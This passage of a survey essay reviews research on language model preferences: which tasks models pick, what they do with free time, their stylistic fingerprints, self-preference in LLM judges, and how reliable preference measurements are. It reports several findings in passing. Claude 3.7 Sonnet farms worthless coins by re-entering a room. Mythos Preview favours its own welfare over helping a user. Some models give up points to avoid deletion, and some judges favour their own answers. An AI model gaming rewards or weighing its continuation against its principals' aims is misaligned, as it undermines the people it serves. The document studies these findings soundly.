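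The lowest-ranked tasks were similar in all four Claude models Anthropic compared, and mostly involved revenge, harassment, sabotage or hacking. The top tasks varied more. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview favoured philosophical questions about its own experience and inventing languages or civilizations. Anthropic then changed the language tasks to see what made them attractive. Inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology was just as popular as inventing a language, but making a simple vocabulary list was much less popular. The model therefore seems to favour complexity and novelty more than languages themselves.

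High-stakes ethical dilemmas were also among the top tasks for several Claude models, which looks inconsistent with the Quora experiment, where all 20 models avoided ethical judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain this, but the form of the request might. In one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks, an employee has found that a vice president underreported events in a drug trial, worries that about 340 colleagues could lose their jobs if this is exposed, and asks for a structured analysis. This gives a model much more to analyse than a short question asking for a verdict. The category "ethical questions" is evidently too broad to predict what a model will choose.

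Anthropic also reworded the choice by asking which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging, telling the model that other agents would do the leftover tasks, or using a casual version in which the model didn't have to do the work. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with the original. The correlation fell to 0.48 when the question was which task was most helpful. In one case the model chose to develop an art experience about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, while acknowledging that the filter was more useful. The ranking therefore reflects more than an attempt to pick the most helpful task.

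These results seem to conflict with Eleos's finding that, among harmless tasks, the same model didn't actually choose complex ones over simple ones. Anthropic's correlations include harmful tasks, which the model probably ranks low however the question is worded, and leaving them out would lower the correlations. But harmful tasks can't fully explain the conflict, because they made up at most 430 of the 3,600 tasks. Another difference is that Eleos tested earlier versions of the model. Until someone repeats Anthropic's analysis on the harmless tasks alone, it remains uncertain whether the model prefers difficult everyday work.

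Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity just before they answered. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that correspond to emotion words and arrange them by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. In all four Claude models, intensity rose with a task's rating, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43. Pleasantness had no consistent relation to the rating, with correlations from −0.14 to +0.22. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of heightened engagement, not necessarily of positive feeling. But the activity was measured before any work began, so it doesn't show that the models put more effort into the tasks they favour.

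### What models do without a set task

Wang and colleagues also collected 20 pieces of free writing from each model. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19) and "lyrical" (17). Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention, and silence and imperfection were also common. The models seldom wrote anything instructive, although users mostly ask them for instructive writing.

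Models from competing companies show a striking amount of agreement. Some of it may come from the labeller, which could apply "contemplative" to almost any thoughtful essay. The prompt probably contributes too, because a request to write about anything, in any style, resembles a creative writing exercise, and models may have learned to respond to those with reflective essays.

The agreement largely disappeared when the researchers gave the models free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B, often got confused by the tools and quit early, so part of the variety reflects ability. But the strongest models also did different things, so a model's essays are a poor guide to what it would do with tools.

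More capable models were also more active. They made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65) and covered more topics in a session (0.56), but the length of their answers to Quora questions hardly changed with capability (0.07). The extra effort appeared when models chose their own activity, not when they answered someone's question. It may not reflect greater enthusiasm for free time, because more capable models are also better at using tools for many steps without getting stuck.

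### Favourite topics, costs and rewards

Tagliabue and Dung looked for each model's favourite topics by sending it three open invitations, 100 times each, and counting keywords in the replies. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned AI and creativity. The wording mattered somewhat, as Opus 4 wrote more about in-between places and glowing sea life when invited to talk about anything it liked.

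The researchers then wrote 20 letters on each model's favourite topics and put them in one room of a virtual environment. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive requests, and criticism that belittled the model. Before starting, each model toured the rooms and saw the beginning of every letter. The rooms changed places between sessions.

Each of the three conditions had ten sessions. In the first, the models explored freely. In the second, they started with 200 coins and paid 20 to enter their favourite room or 2 to enter the criticism room. In the third, they earned 2 coins in their favourite room and 20 in the criticism room. The table gives the share of letters each model read from its favourite room. An even spread over the four rooms would give 25%.

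| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung conclude that stated and chosen topics matched for the two Claude 4 models but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the first rooms the models entered suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had some preference for its favourite topics. The researchers introduced the coins only after a model had read four letters, so the first choices from all 30 of its sessions can be combined. Opus 4 started with its favourite topics in 23 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 16, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then spread its reading evenly, and in four of its ten free sessions it read exactly two letters in every room.

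The shares in the last two columns include the four letters read before the coins appeared, so they understate how much the coins changed the models' behaviour. The costs were also mild. With 200 coins, a model could enter its favourite room ten times and read as many letters as it liked each time. Sonnet 4 often failed to understand this and paid repeatedly, so some of its shift away from the favourite room could be due to poor planning.

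Rewards had a stronger effect. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters of criticism per session and 2.5 letters on its favourite topics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 5.8 and 2.3. Entering a room earned coins but reading did not, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly entered and left the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics than letters of criticism, 3.6 against 3.3. In one session, it stopped visiting rooms and wrote about resisting the temptation to collect coins.

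The coins had no use, and the researchers never explained their purpose. A counter in the prompt was still enough to draw two of the models away from topics they otherwise favoured, perhaps because post-training rewards models for raising scores. A preference that worthless coins can override is probably not very strong, though it could still affect a model's choices when there is no competing incentive.

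There was little sign of tedium aversion in the rooms. During free exploration, Opus 4 read 2.1 repetitive letters per session, compared with 2.0 letters about coding and 2.0 of criticism. Reading a single repetitive letter is much less tedious than doing 160 temperature conversions, so the aversion may only appear in long tasks.

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire about their own wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 normally, but 204 when the prompt also told it to put its answer in a code block. This sensitivity to formatting is a reason to give its self-ratings less weight than its choice of rooms.

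### Whether the preferences are emergent

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, models avoid tedious work, even though developers want them to do it for paying customers. Many models also prefer abstract reflection to troubleshooting, despite intensive training in coding. The researchers even say that AIs have their own "private" preferences, much as individual people do.

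By this argument, developers probably didn't intend these preferences, but that doesn't mean the preferences originated with the models. People complain about dull work in much of the text that models learn from, and a model could pick up that pattern before post-training begins. Post-training could also produce a preference by accident, for example if the people or models scoring the answers favoured thoughtful prose. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after post-training to distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues had no access to the earlier versions, known as base models, which they list as a limitation.

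Companies train on much of the same public text and use similar post-training methods, and either could explain why their models agree. The trend with capability could also come from differences in training, because more capable models tend to be newer and their developers may have trained them differently.

At least one habit that looked spontaneous probably came from training. Mythos Preview often brought up its uncertainty about whether it has experiences, sometimes unprompted. Anthropic estimated which training examples contributed most to these outputs and often found material about Claude's character, including uncertainty about consciousness. The model's preference for philosophical tasks could have a similar origin, although Anthropic didn't report tracing it.

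Some of the apparent preferences may also be explained by other features of the tasks. If models avoid real estate assignments because the files are missing, the avoidance isn't evidence that they dislike real estate. Models' awareness of being tested is less of a concern for tedious tasks than for harmful or obscene requests. Aversion to tedium is therefore the strongest proposed example, provided that further tests rule out fear of making mistakes as the cause.

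Some preferences change quickly between releases. Mythos Preview chose improvements to its own welfare over minor help to a user more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 chose such improvements over helpfulness less often than most earlier models. Someone who fits prompts to one version's preferences may have to recheck those prompts when the next version comes out.

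## Stable habits of style, and whether they are preferences

Language models have writing habits distinctive enough that a computer program can often identify which model wrote a text, even after the text has been translated or its formatting removed. These habits hold across many topics but can change a great deal from one release to the next. They don't show that a model has a preference, which would require it to choose its own style over another.

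### Naming the model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured stylistic habits by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to identify which chatbot wrote an answer. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

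To find out what gave the models away, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the answers | Correct guesses (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters put in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
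| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most answers. For example, GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Claude also used less bold text and fewer headers than the other models. But the classifier still works after translation replaces the English words, so it must also use the content of the answers, such as how much detail they give.

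Length can't explain much of the result, even though more detailed answers are longer and length survives both translation and shuffling. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy at identifying which model wrote an answer fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, with chance at 25%.

Each altered version of the texts still contains some consistent difference between the models, but it may be a different habit each time, because each classifier was trained on the altered texts.

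The habits also carry over to new material. A classifier trained on mostly artificial dialogues correctly identified the source of answers to real users' questions 92.4% of the time. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in books by ten recent models, which averaged 49,000 words. They used a small language model to measure how predictable each word was and how this changed from one word to the next. Books by the same model had similar patterns across genres, whereas a standard measure of meaning grouped the books by genre.

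Classifiers have trouble with models missing from their training data. Shetty and colleagues report that the performance of existing methods dropped by up to 70% when a model was left out of the training data, and by up to 90% when the training data also held only three to five books per model. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok-2, then had it assign Grok-2's answers to the remaining models. It attributed 82.8% of them to GPT-4o. Grok-2's habits are distinctive enough to recognise, but still close to GPT-4o's.

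### Where the habits come from

Training data is the obvious source of these habits, and Sun and colleagues show how easily a style can pass from one model to another. They trained two different base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of a third base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

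The examples a model learns from in post-training can therefore largely determine how it writes. This makes it harder to interpret a habit as the model's own taste, because the model may have copied it from another model's output.

Data isn't the only cause, however. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models from scratch, without post-training, to keep the data the same. Three models of different sizes learned from the same 100 billion tokens, and a classifier identified which model had written a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

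They then trained three models of the same size that differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Accuracy was still 46.1%. When they kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting values, accuracy was 39.9%.

Two developers could therefore follow the same recipe and still get models with different habits, though the differences are small compared with those between commercial chatbots. A simple classifier that only counted word pieces did almost as well on the three seeds as a full neural network, at 44.5%, so the seed seems to affect mainly how often a model uses particular words. Nobody designed these differences, and it would be odd to say that a model prefers a word more because its training data came in a different order. But the origin of a habit can't settle whether it is a preference, since a preference can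 have an accidental cause, as Tony's dislike of pepperoni pizza did.

### What "stable" means

Linguists call one person's characteristic way of using language an idiolect. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) apply this term to language models. They compared a 2024 collection of texts from six models with texts they generated in 2026 by giving the same prompts to six mostly newer models. The prompts covered climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation.

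One measure was how often the models used contractions such as "don't" and "it's" when writing about health misinformation. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Collection | Contractions per million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 |
| Claude Haiku (earlier version) | 2024 | 2,550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 |

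Claude Haiku 4.5 used a contraction about every 33 words, and GPT-5.4 Mini used one about every 800. Most of Gemini's contractions were negative ones like "don't", while most other models used forms like "it's" more often.

These habits recur when the same model writes again. Rudnicka and Juzek ran an older model, Mistral 7B, twice with different random seeds and got 3,631 and 3,688 contractions per million words, a difference of less than 2%. But the original 2024 run had produced only 2,956. The researchers tried to copy the original settings but couldn't control for changes in the software that runs the model. A habit may therefore shift somewhat even when the model stays the same.

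The habits are much less stable between releases. Claude Haiku 4.5 used contractions twelve times as often as the earlier version. It also opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The two families' use of these disclaimers had moved in opposite directions since 2024.

Rudnicka and Juzek also looked for the main differences in how often the models used 150 common words. The largest difference accounted for 37.6% of the variation and followed the date of the collection more closely than the developer. The 2024 texts contained more words like "individuals", "professionals" and "significant", and the 2026 texts more words like "because", "but" and "truth". All six models in the 2024 collection fell on one side, and five of the six in the 2026 collection fell on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024, so it fits the pattern too.

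This analysis covers a single topic, and many of the models are small, so the shift may look different on other topics or in larger models. But it suggests that someone who has learned how "Claude" or "ChatGPT" writes has learned how one version of it writes.

### How much models write alike

Other researchers emphasize how similar models are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity between answers, with 1 for a perfect match. For 79% of the prompts, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success.

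A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two independent answers would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. They acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if they come from models with little in common.

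In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. This suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but models seem to repeat ideas more than this would explain.

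It is unclear whether people would repeat themselves less. In a new test with 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river, but this comparison is also old and popular among people. They tried to collect human answers for a baseline but dropped the idea because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, have a human baseline, though for style, not ideas. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of published British texts, told the chat models to continue "in the same manner and style", and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. Most models differed from the originals in the same ways. Their prose was denser with information and less conversational, and it referred to things more explicitly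 where the human author had relied on context.

Base models, which have had no post-training, often stayed closer to the human text, and the base version of Llama 3.1 matched it best overall. This suggests that post-training causes much of the shared drift, but the comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models only continued the text while the chat models were also asked to write at least 5,000 words.

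A reader might hardly notice a difference between two models that a classifier can easily tell apart, because the classifier can combine many weak clues. Suppose one model uses each of 25 phrases in 60% of its answers and another uses each of them in 40%. Guessing the model from a single phrase is right only 60% of the time. If the phrases occur independently, however, going with the majority of all 25 clues is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 such phrases the figure is about 98%.

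Models from competing companies converged on a taste for contemplative free essays. A prompt that suits a shared habit like this could work with many models, but one that suits Claude Haiku 4.5's use of contractions may not even suit the next Claude Haiku.

### Why a habit may not be a preference

Rudnicka and Juzek distinguish an idiolect, which emerges from a speaker's history, from style, meaning deliberate choices about tone and formality. They think models' habits resemble an idiolect. A habit can still be a preference, though. Tony's refusal of pizza still counted as a preference after it had become a habit, because he had an alternative and rejected it.

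Every stylistic habit is arguably a preference in a very thin sense, because the model favors some tokens over others. Each time it writes "don't", it has also given some probability to "do" and "not", just as it assigns probabilities to A and B in a forced choice. The difference is that the answer A stands for an option described in the prompt, and "don't" doesn't stand for anything other than the word itself.

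The most direct test would be to take one answer, change only its style, and ask the model which version it would rather write. Researchers would present the versions in both orders and then have the model write in the style it picked. If models with a strong habit of using contractions regularly chose the version with contractions, that would be good evidence that the habit is also a preference.

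Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, come fairly close to such a test. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence requirements for a story, covering events, characters, settings and style, and asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. A simple classifier identified the model from its selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

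Models thus make recognisable choices even when they write none of the text. They chose 20 of 200 options, which is better evidence of preference than a habit of writing "certainly". However, they were asked which requirements would be useful, and only some of the requirements concerned style. The result shows that models have consistent tastes in stories, but it is weaker evidence of whether they like their own prose.

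### Judges that favour their own text

LLM judges provide another kind of evidence, because a judge that compares two answers is choosing between their styles as well as their content. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that early researchers found that judges agreed well with people, but also favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers (self-preference).

Chae and colleagues describe two explanations of self-preference from 2024 that are still influential. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues attributed self-preference to familiarity, because judges favoured text with low perplexity, which is text they found more predictable. If this is right, self-preference is partly a preference for a familiar style, and judges should also favour other authors who write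 that way.

But a judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better. Later researchers therefore focused on cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival. Even in those cases, picking its own answer may not show bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge may just be making a mistake, since a model that gets a question wrong will often have trouble judging other answers to it.

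Their solution is to run each comparison twice. The judge first compares its own inferior answer with a better one. It then compares the same better answer with an inferior answer from a different model. The measure of self-preference is

self-preference = P(picks its own inferior answer) − P(picks the other model's inferior answer).

If a judge picks its own bad answer 40% of the time and another model's bad answer 35% of the time, it would make most of these mistakes whoever wrote the answer, and only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

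Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still favoured their own answers. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B's self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining self-preference was about zero in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The control therefore explains less of the bias in the larger Qwen2.5 models, which is a reason to repeat the test on current models.

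The remaining effect may not be about style either. The same error that leads a model to give a wrong answer will also lead it to vote for that answer as judge, while another model's wrong answer may contain a mistake that it can detect. To rule this out, researchers would have to match the two inferior answers in content as well as quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven of the eight judges still showed this bias without the grading instructions. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. This fits a preference for familiar writing, but the same difficulty arises here, because related models may also share opinions about the right treatment.

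Chae and colleagues avoid the problem of style by having the ten models grade the selections of story requirements without telling them which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers left out two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings at two neighbouring points on the scale. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found an average self-preference of only 0.003 points.

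So models made recognisable choices but didn't favour those choices when they saw them again. The self-preference found in other studies could come from the writing itself, which this design removes. Those studies could also have failed to control fully for quality, as Chae and colleagues suggest. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it includes no text in the models' own words.

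In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection with a label naming its supposed author. They gave their own selections an average of 4.92 points under the label "your own selection" and 4.50 under "another language model". They gave other models' selections 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels. The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference.

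In the medical study, by contrast, revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. Real names may affect judges differently from anonymous labels. Chae and colleagues cite work by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so judges may respond to a model's reputation as well as to the idea that a text is their own.

Self-preference is weak evidence that models prefer their own style. Quality and uncertainty explain much of it, labels can produce a similar effect, and what remains could reflect shared beliefs.

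### Writing differently on request

If a model's style were a strong preference, it might persist when a user asks for something else, but simple features such as formatting don't. Sun and colleagues told models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, and the models could do so. A newly trained classifier still identified the model 91.4% of the time, so the models kept other habits that nobody had told them to change.

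The prompt can also affect which ideas a model produces. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in several ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

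A system prompt can also have a large effect on style. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and its style was closer to GPT-4's than to that of GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. Some of the style people associate with a model may therefore come from the service's system prompt.

Imitating a particular person is harder. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on imitating 400 authors. For each author, they gave each model five writing samples and a summary of a text by that author, and asked for a new version of the text in the author's style. A separate program then judged whether the original and the imitation had the same author. The table gives the range across the six models, or across four when no samples were given.

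| Kind of text | Judged to be the same author, five samples | Same, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Models scored high on news, but they did almost as well without having seen any of the journalist's work. The program probably relied partly on the topic, or on conventions that most journalists share. Samples helped more with emails and blogs, though the blog imitations still mostly failed. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

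Rudnicka and Juzek claim that users can't remove a model's idiolect by prompting, although they didn't test this. The other results support a weaker claim, that users can change the features they name but have trouble removing the ones they don't.

The models may keep their usual style because they can't write like an ordinary blogger, so this persistence still isn't evidence of a preference. But Milička and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 imitated human texts better than the chat version did, so the ability seems to exist before post-training. Post-training might weaken that ability, or leave it intact and make the assistant's usual style much more likely. Only the second would resemble a preference, and imitation tests alone can't show which happened.

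People don't fully remove the model's style when they edit by hand either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 participants to edit a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like their own writing. The edits brought the drafts closer to the participants' unaided writing, but the final versions were still closer in style to the model's writing than to their own. The participants didn't seem to notice, as they considered the edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

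## Whether preferences hold across questions, roles and settings

Language models' broadest preferences usually hold when researchers reword a question, but finer rankings often change, and a new role can reverse even a strong preference. These results bear on the second premise of the argument for prompting to a preference, that a model's dispositions belong to the model and not only to the question or the role. Most of the evidence concerns outcomes, such as a shutdown or a sum of money, and much less concerns the tasks a user might set.

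### Five ways of asking

Studies of model preferences often disagree, and it's hard to tell why, because they differ in their models, their options and their instruments. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and options fixed and changed only the instrument. The options were 15 outcomes that might affect a model's welfare, including shutdown, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and free time. Eight models responded to them through five instruments:

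- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction by the model of which of two outcomes it is about to choose
- a numerical ramp, in which the model plays for points and the best-paid move also brings about the outcome, at an intensity that rises in numbered steps until the model gives up the points
- a verbal ramp, which works the same way but describes the intensity in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another

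Each model went through everything five times, which produced 11,400 scored answers. For the five models with complete scores, Hung then divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| All models rank the outcomes alike, whatever the instrument | 17.9% |
| The instrument changes the ranking in the same way for all models | 29.7% |
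| Models differ from one another, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Models differ from one another in ways that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| The same question gets different answers on different occasions | 31.1% |

Differences between models make up 21.3% of the variance, of which 2.7% holds across instruments and 18.6% depends on the instrument. Hung's main result is that the instrument-dependent part accounts for 87.6% of the differences between models. To see what share chance alone would produce, Hung generated 200 artificial data sets in which every model had a single set of preferences and the instrument had no effect. The same calculation gave 27.8% on average, and 95% of the data sets came out below 36.5%.

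The 87.6% covers only differences between models. It leaves out preferences that all the models share, which would also matter to someone who uses just one model. For a single model, the part of the ranking that holds across instruments accounts for 20.6% of the variation (17.9% plus 2.7%), and the part that depends on the instrument accounts for 48.3% (29.7% plus 18.6%). Leaving aside the variation between repetitions, about 30% of the variation in one model's scores is stable. This is more than the 12.4% that Hung's main result suggests, but most of the variation still depends on the instrument.

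Hung also calculated a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the measured difference between models would reappear with new instruments and new answers:

reliability = D / (D + I/n + R/(n × r)).

D (0.028) is the variance from differences between models that hold across instruments, I (0.196) is the variance from differences that depend on the instrument, and R (0.328) is the variance between repetitions. With n = 5 instruments and r = 5 repetitions, the reliability is 0.348. With one answer from one instrument, it is 0.051, so about 95% of the measured variance would come from the instrument or from chance.

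Repeating the same questions more often helps little, because it reduces only the last term. Ten repetitions instead of five would raise the reliability to 0.378, while ten instruments instead of five would raise it to 0.516. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, the sum of the last two terms must fall to a quarter of D, or 0.007. With five repetitions and n instruments, the sum is about 0.262/n, so a researcher would need about 38 instruments.

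Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. But forced choice was uncorrelated with the numerical ramp (0.01) and negatively correlated with the verbal ramp (−0.29). Hung wrote some of the verbal ramp's wording and acknowledges that a mistake there could explain the negative correlation.

Another possibility is that the ramps measure how much of an outcome a model will accept in return for points, rather than how it ranks outcomes. A person can prefer tea to coffee and still refuse to pay extra for either. If this explains the disagreement, the preferences may be more stable than they look, but users still wouldn't know which measurement predicts how a model will respond to their prompts.

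Reliability also varied with the outcome, and was 0.894 for human oversight and 0.769 for criticism. The outcomes closest to ordinary work were engaging work, at 0.624, and repetitive work, at 0.460. Reliability was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's parameters and memory across conversations. A zero means that Hung couldn't separate differences between the models from noise, so the models weren't necessarily indifferent to these outcomes.

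These results are only a rough guide to task preferences. Hung asked about outcomes and never had the models do the work they chose. Hung also left three of the eight models out of the analysis, including Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Hung carried out the study alone during a research sprint in August 2026. Still, the main figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one model, any one instrument, or the four outcomes least suited to the verbal ramp.

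Smaller changes in the form of the question seem to matter less. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a list of twelve, either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. Each model rated the same tasks above and below doing nothing in both formats. The sizes of the ratings differed, partly because both models often refused to choose between two disfavoured tasks when answering in free text. The direction of a strong preference may therefore be more reliable than its size.

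### Trading points against costs

Hung took the numerical ramp from *Beyond Mimicry*, by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025). They told models to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points and to score as high as possible. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, ranked from 0 to 10, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. A model that weighs penalties against points should pick 3 while the penalty is low and stop at some higher rank.

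Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, with 550 answers for each of the 48 combinations. They found coherent trade-offs in only 5 combinations, or 10.4%. Their introduction gives 8.3% because it leaves out the one combination with a gradual switch and includes only the four with a sharp one. Another 17 combinations showed weaker or less regular trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

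The coherent cases were quite different from one another. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as there was any risk of deletion, but showed no comparable trade-off for other penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only when the risk of deletion reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed gradually as restrictions on its capabilities became stricter.

The 10.4% figure probably understates how regular the choices were. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they never reversed direction across 11 ranks. Mikaelson and colleagues had 50 answers at each rank, so for a model that picks 3 half the time, the measured rate would typically differ from the true rate by about seven percentage points. Small reversals are therefore likely even if the underlying preference is steady. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of capability restrictions, but they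 still fell into the weak group because the change was irregular.

A model that makes no trade-offs isn't necessarily incoherent either. The prompt told the models to maximize their points, so a model that always picked 3 was following the instruction. Its choices show that the instruction outweighed any drawback of picking 3, but not whether the drawback had any effect. Similarly, a model could have a preference that appears when it is free to choose but not when a user requests a particular piece of work.

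### One ranking or several

A model that answers the same question differently each time may have one ranking with randomness added, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, or it may switch between several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested both explanations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

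If a model has one noisy ranking and chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

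Several consistent rankings can produce such a circle. Suppose a model uses the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind:

P(X over Y) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(s_Xk − s_Yk))].

The sum runs over the rankings, k. The language model uses ranking k with probability π_k. When it uses that ranking, it guesses at random with probability α_k and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule with the ranking's scores, s. This mixture of rankings predicted new choices better than a single ranking mainly for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of rankings varied widely. For example, Gemma 4 31B needed one for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

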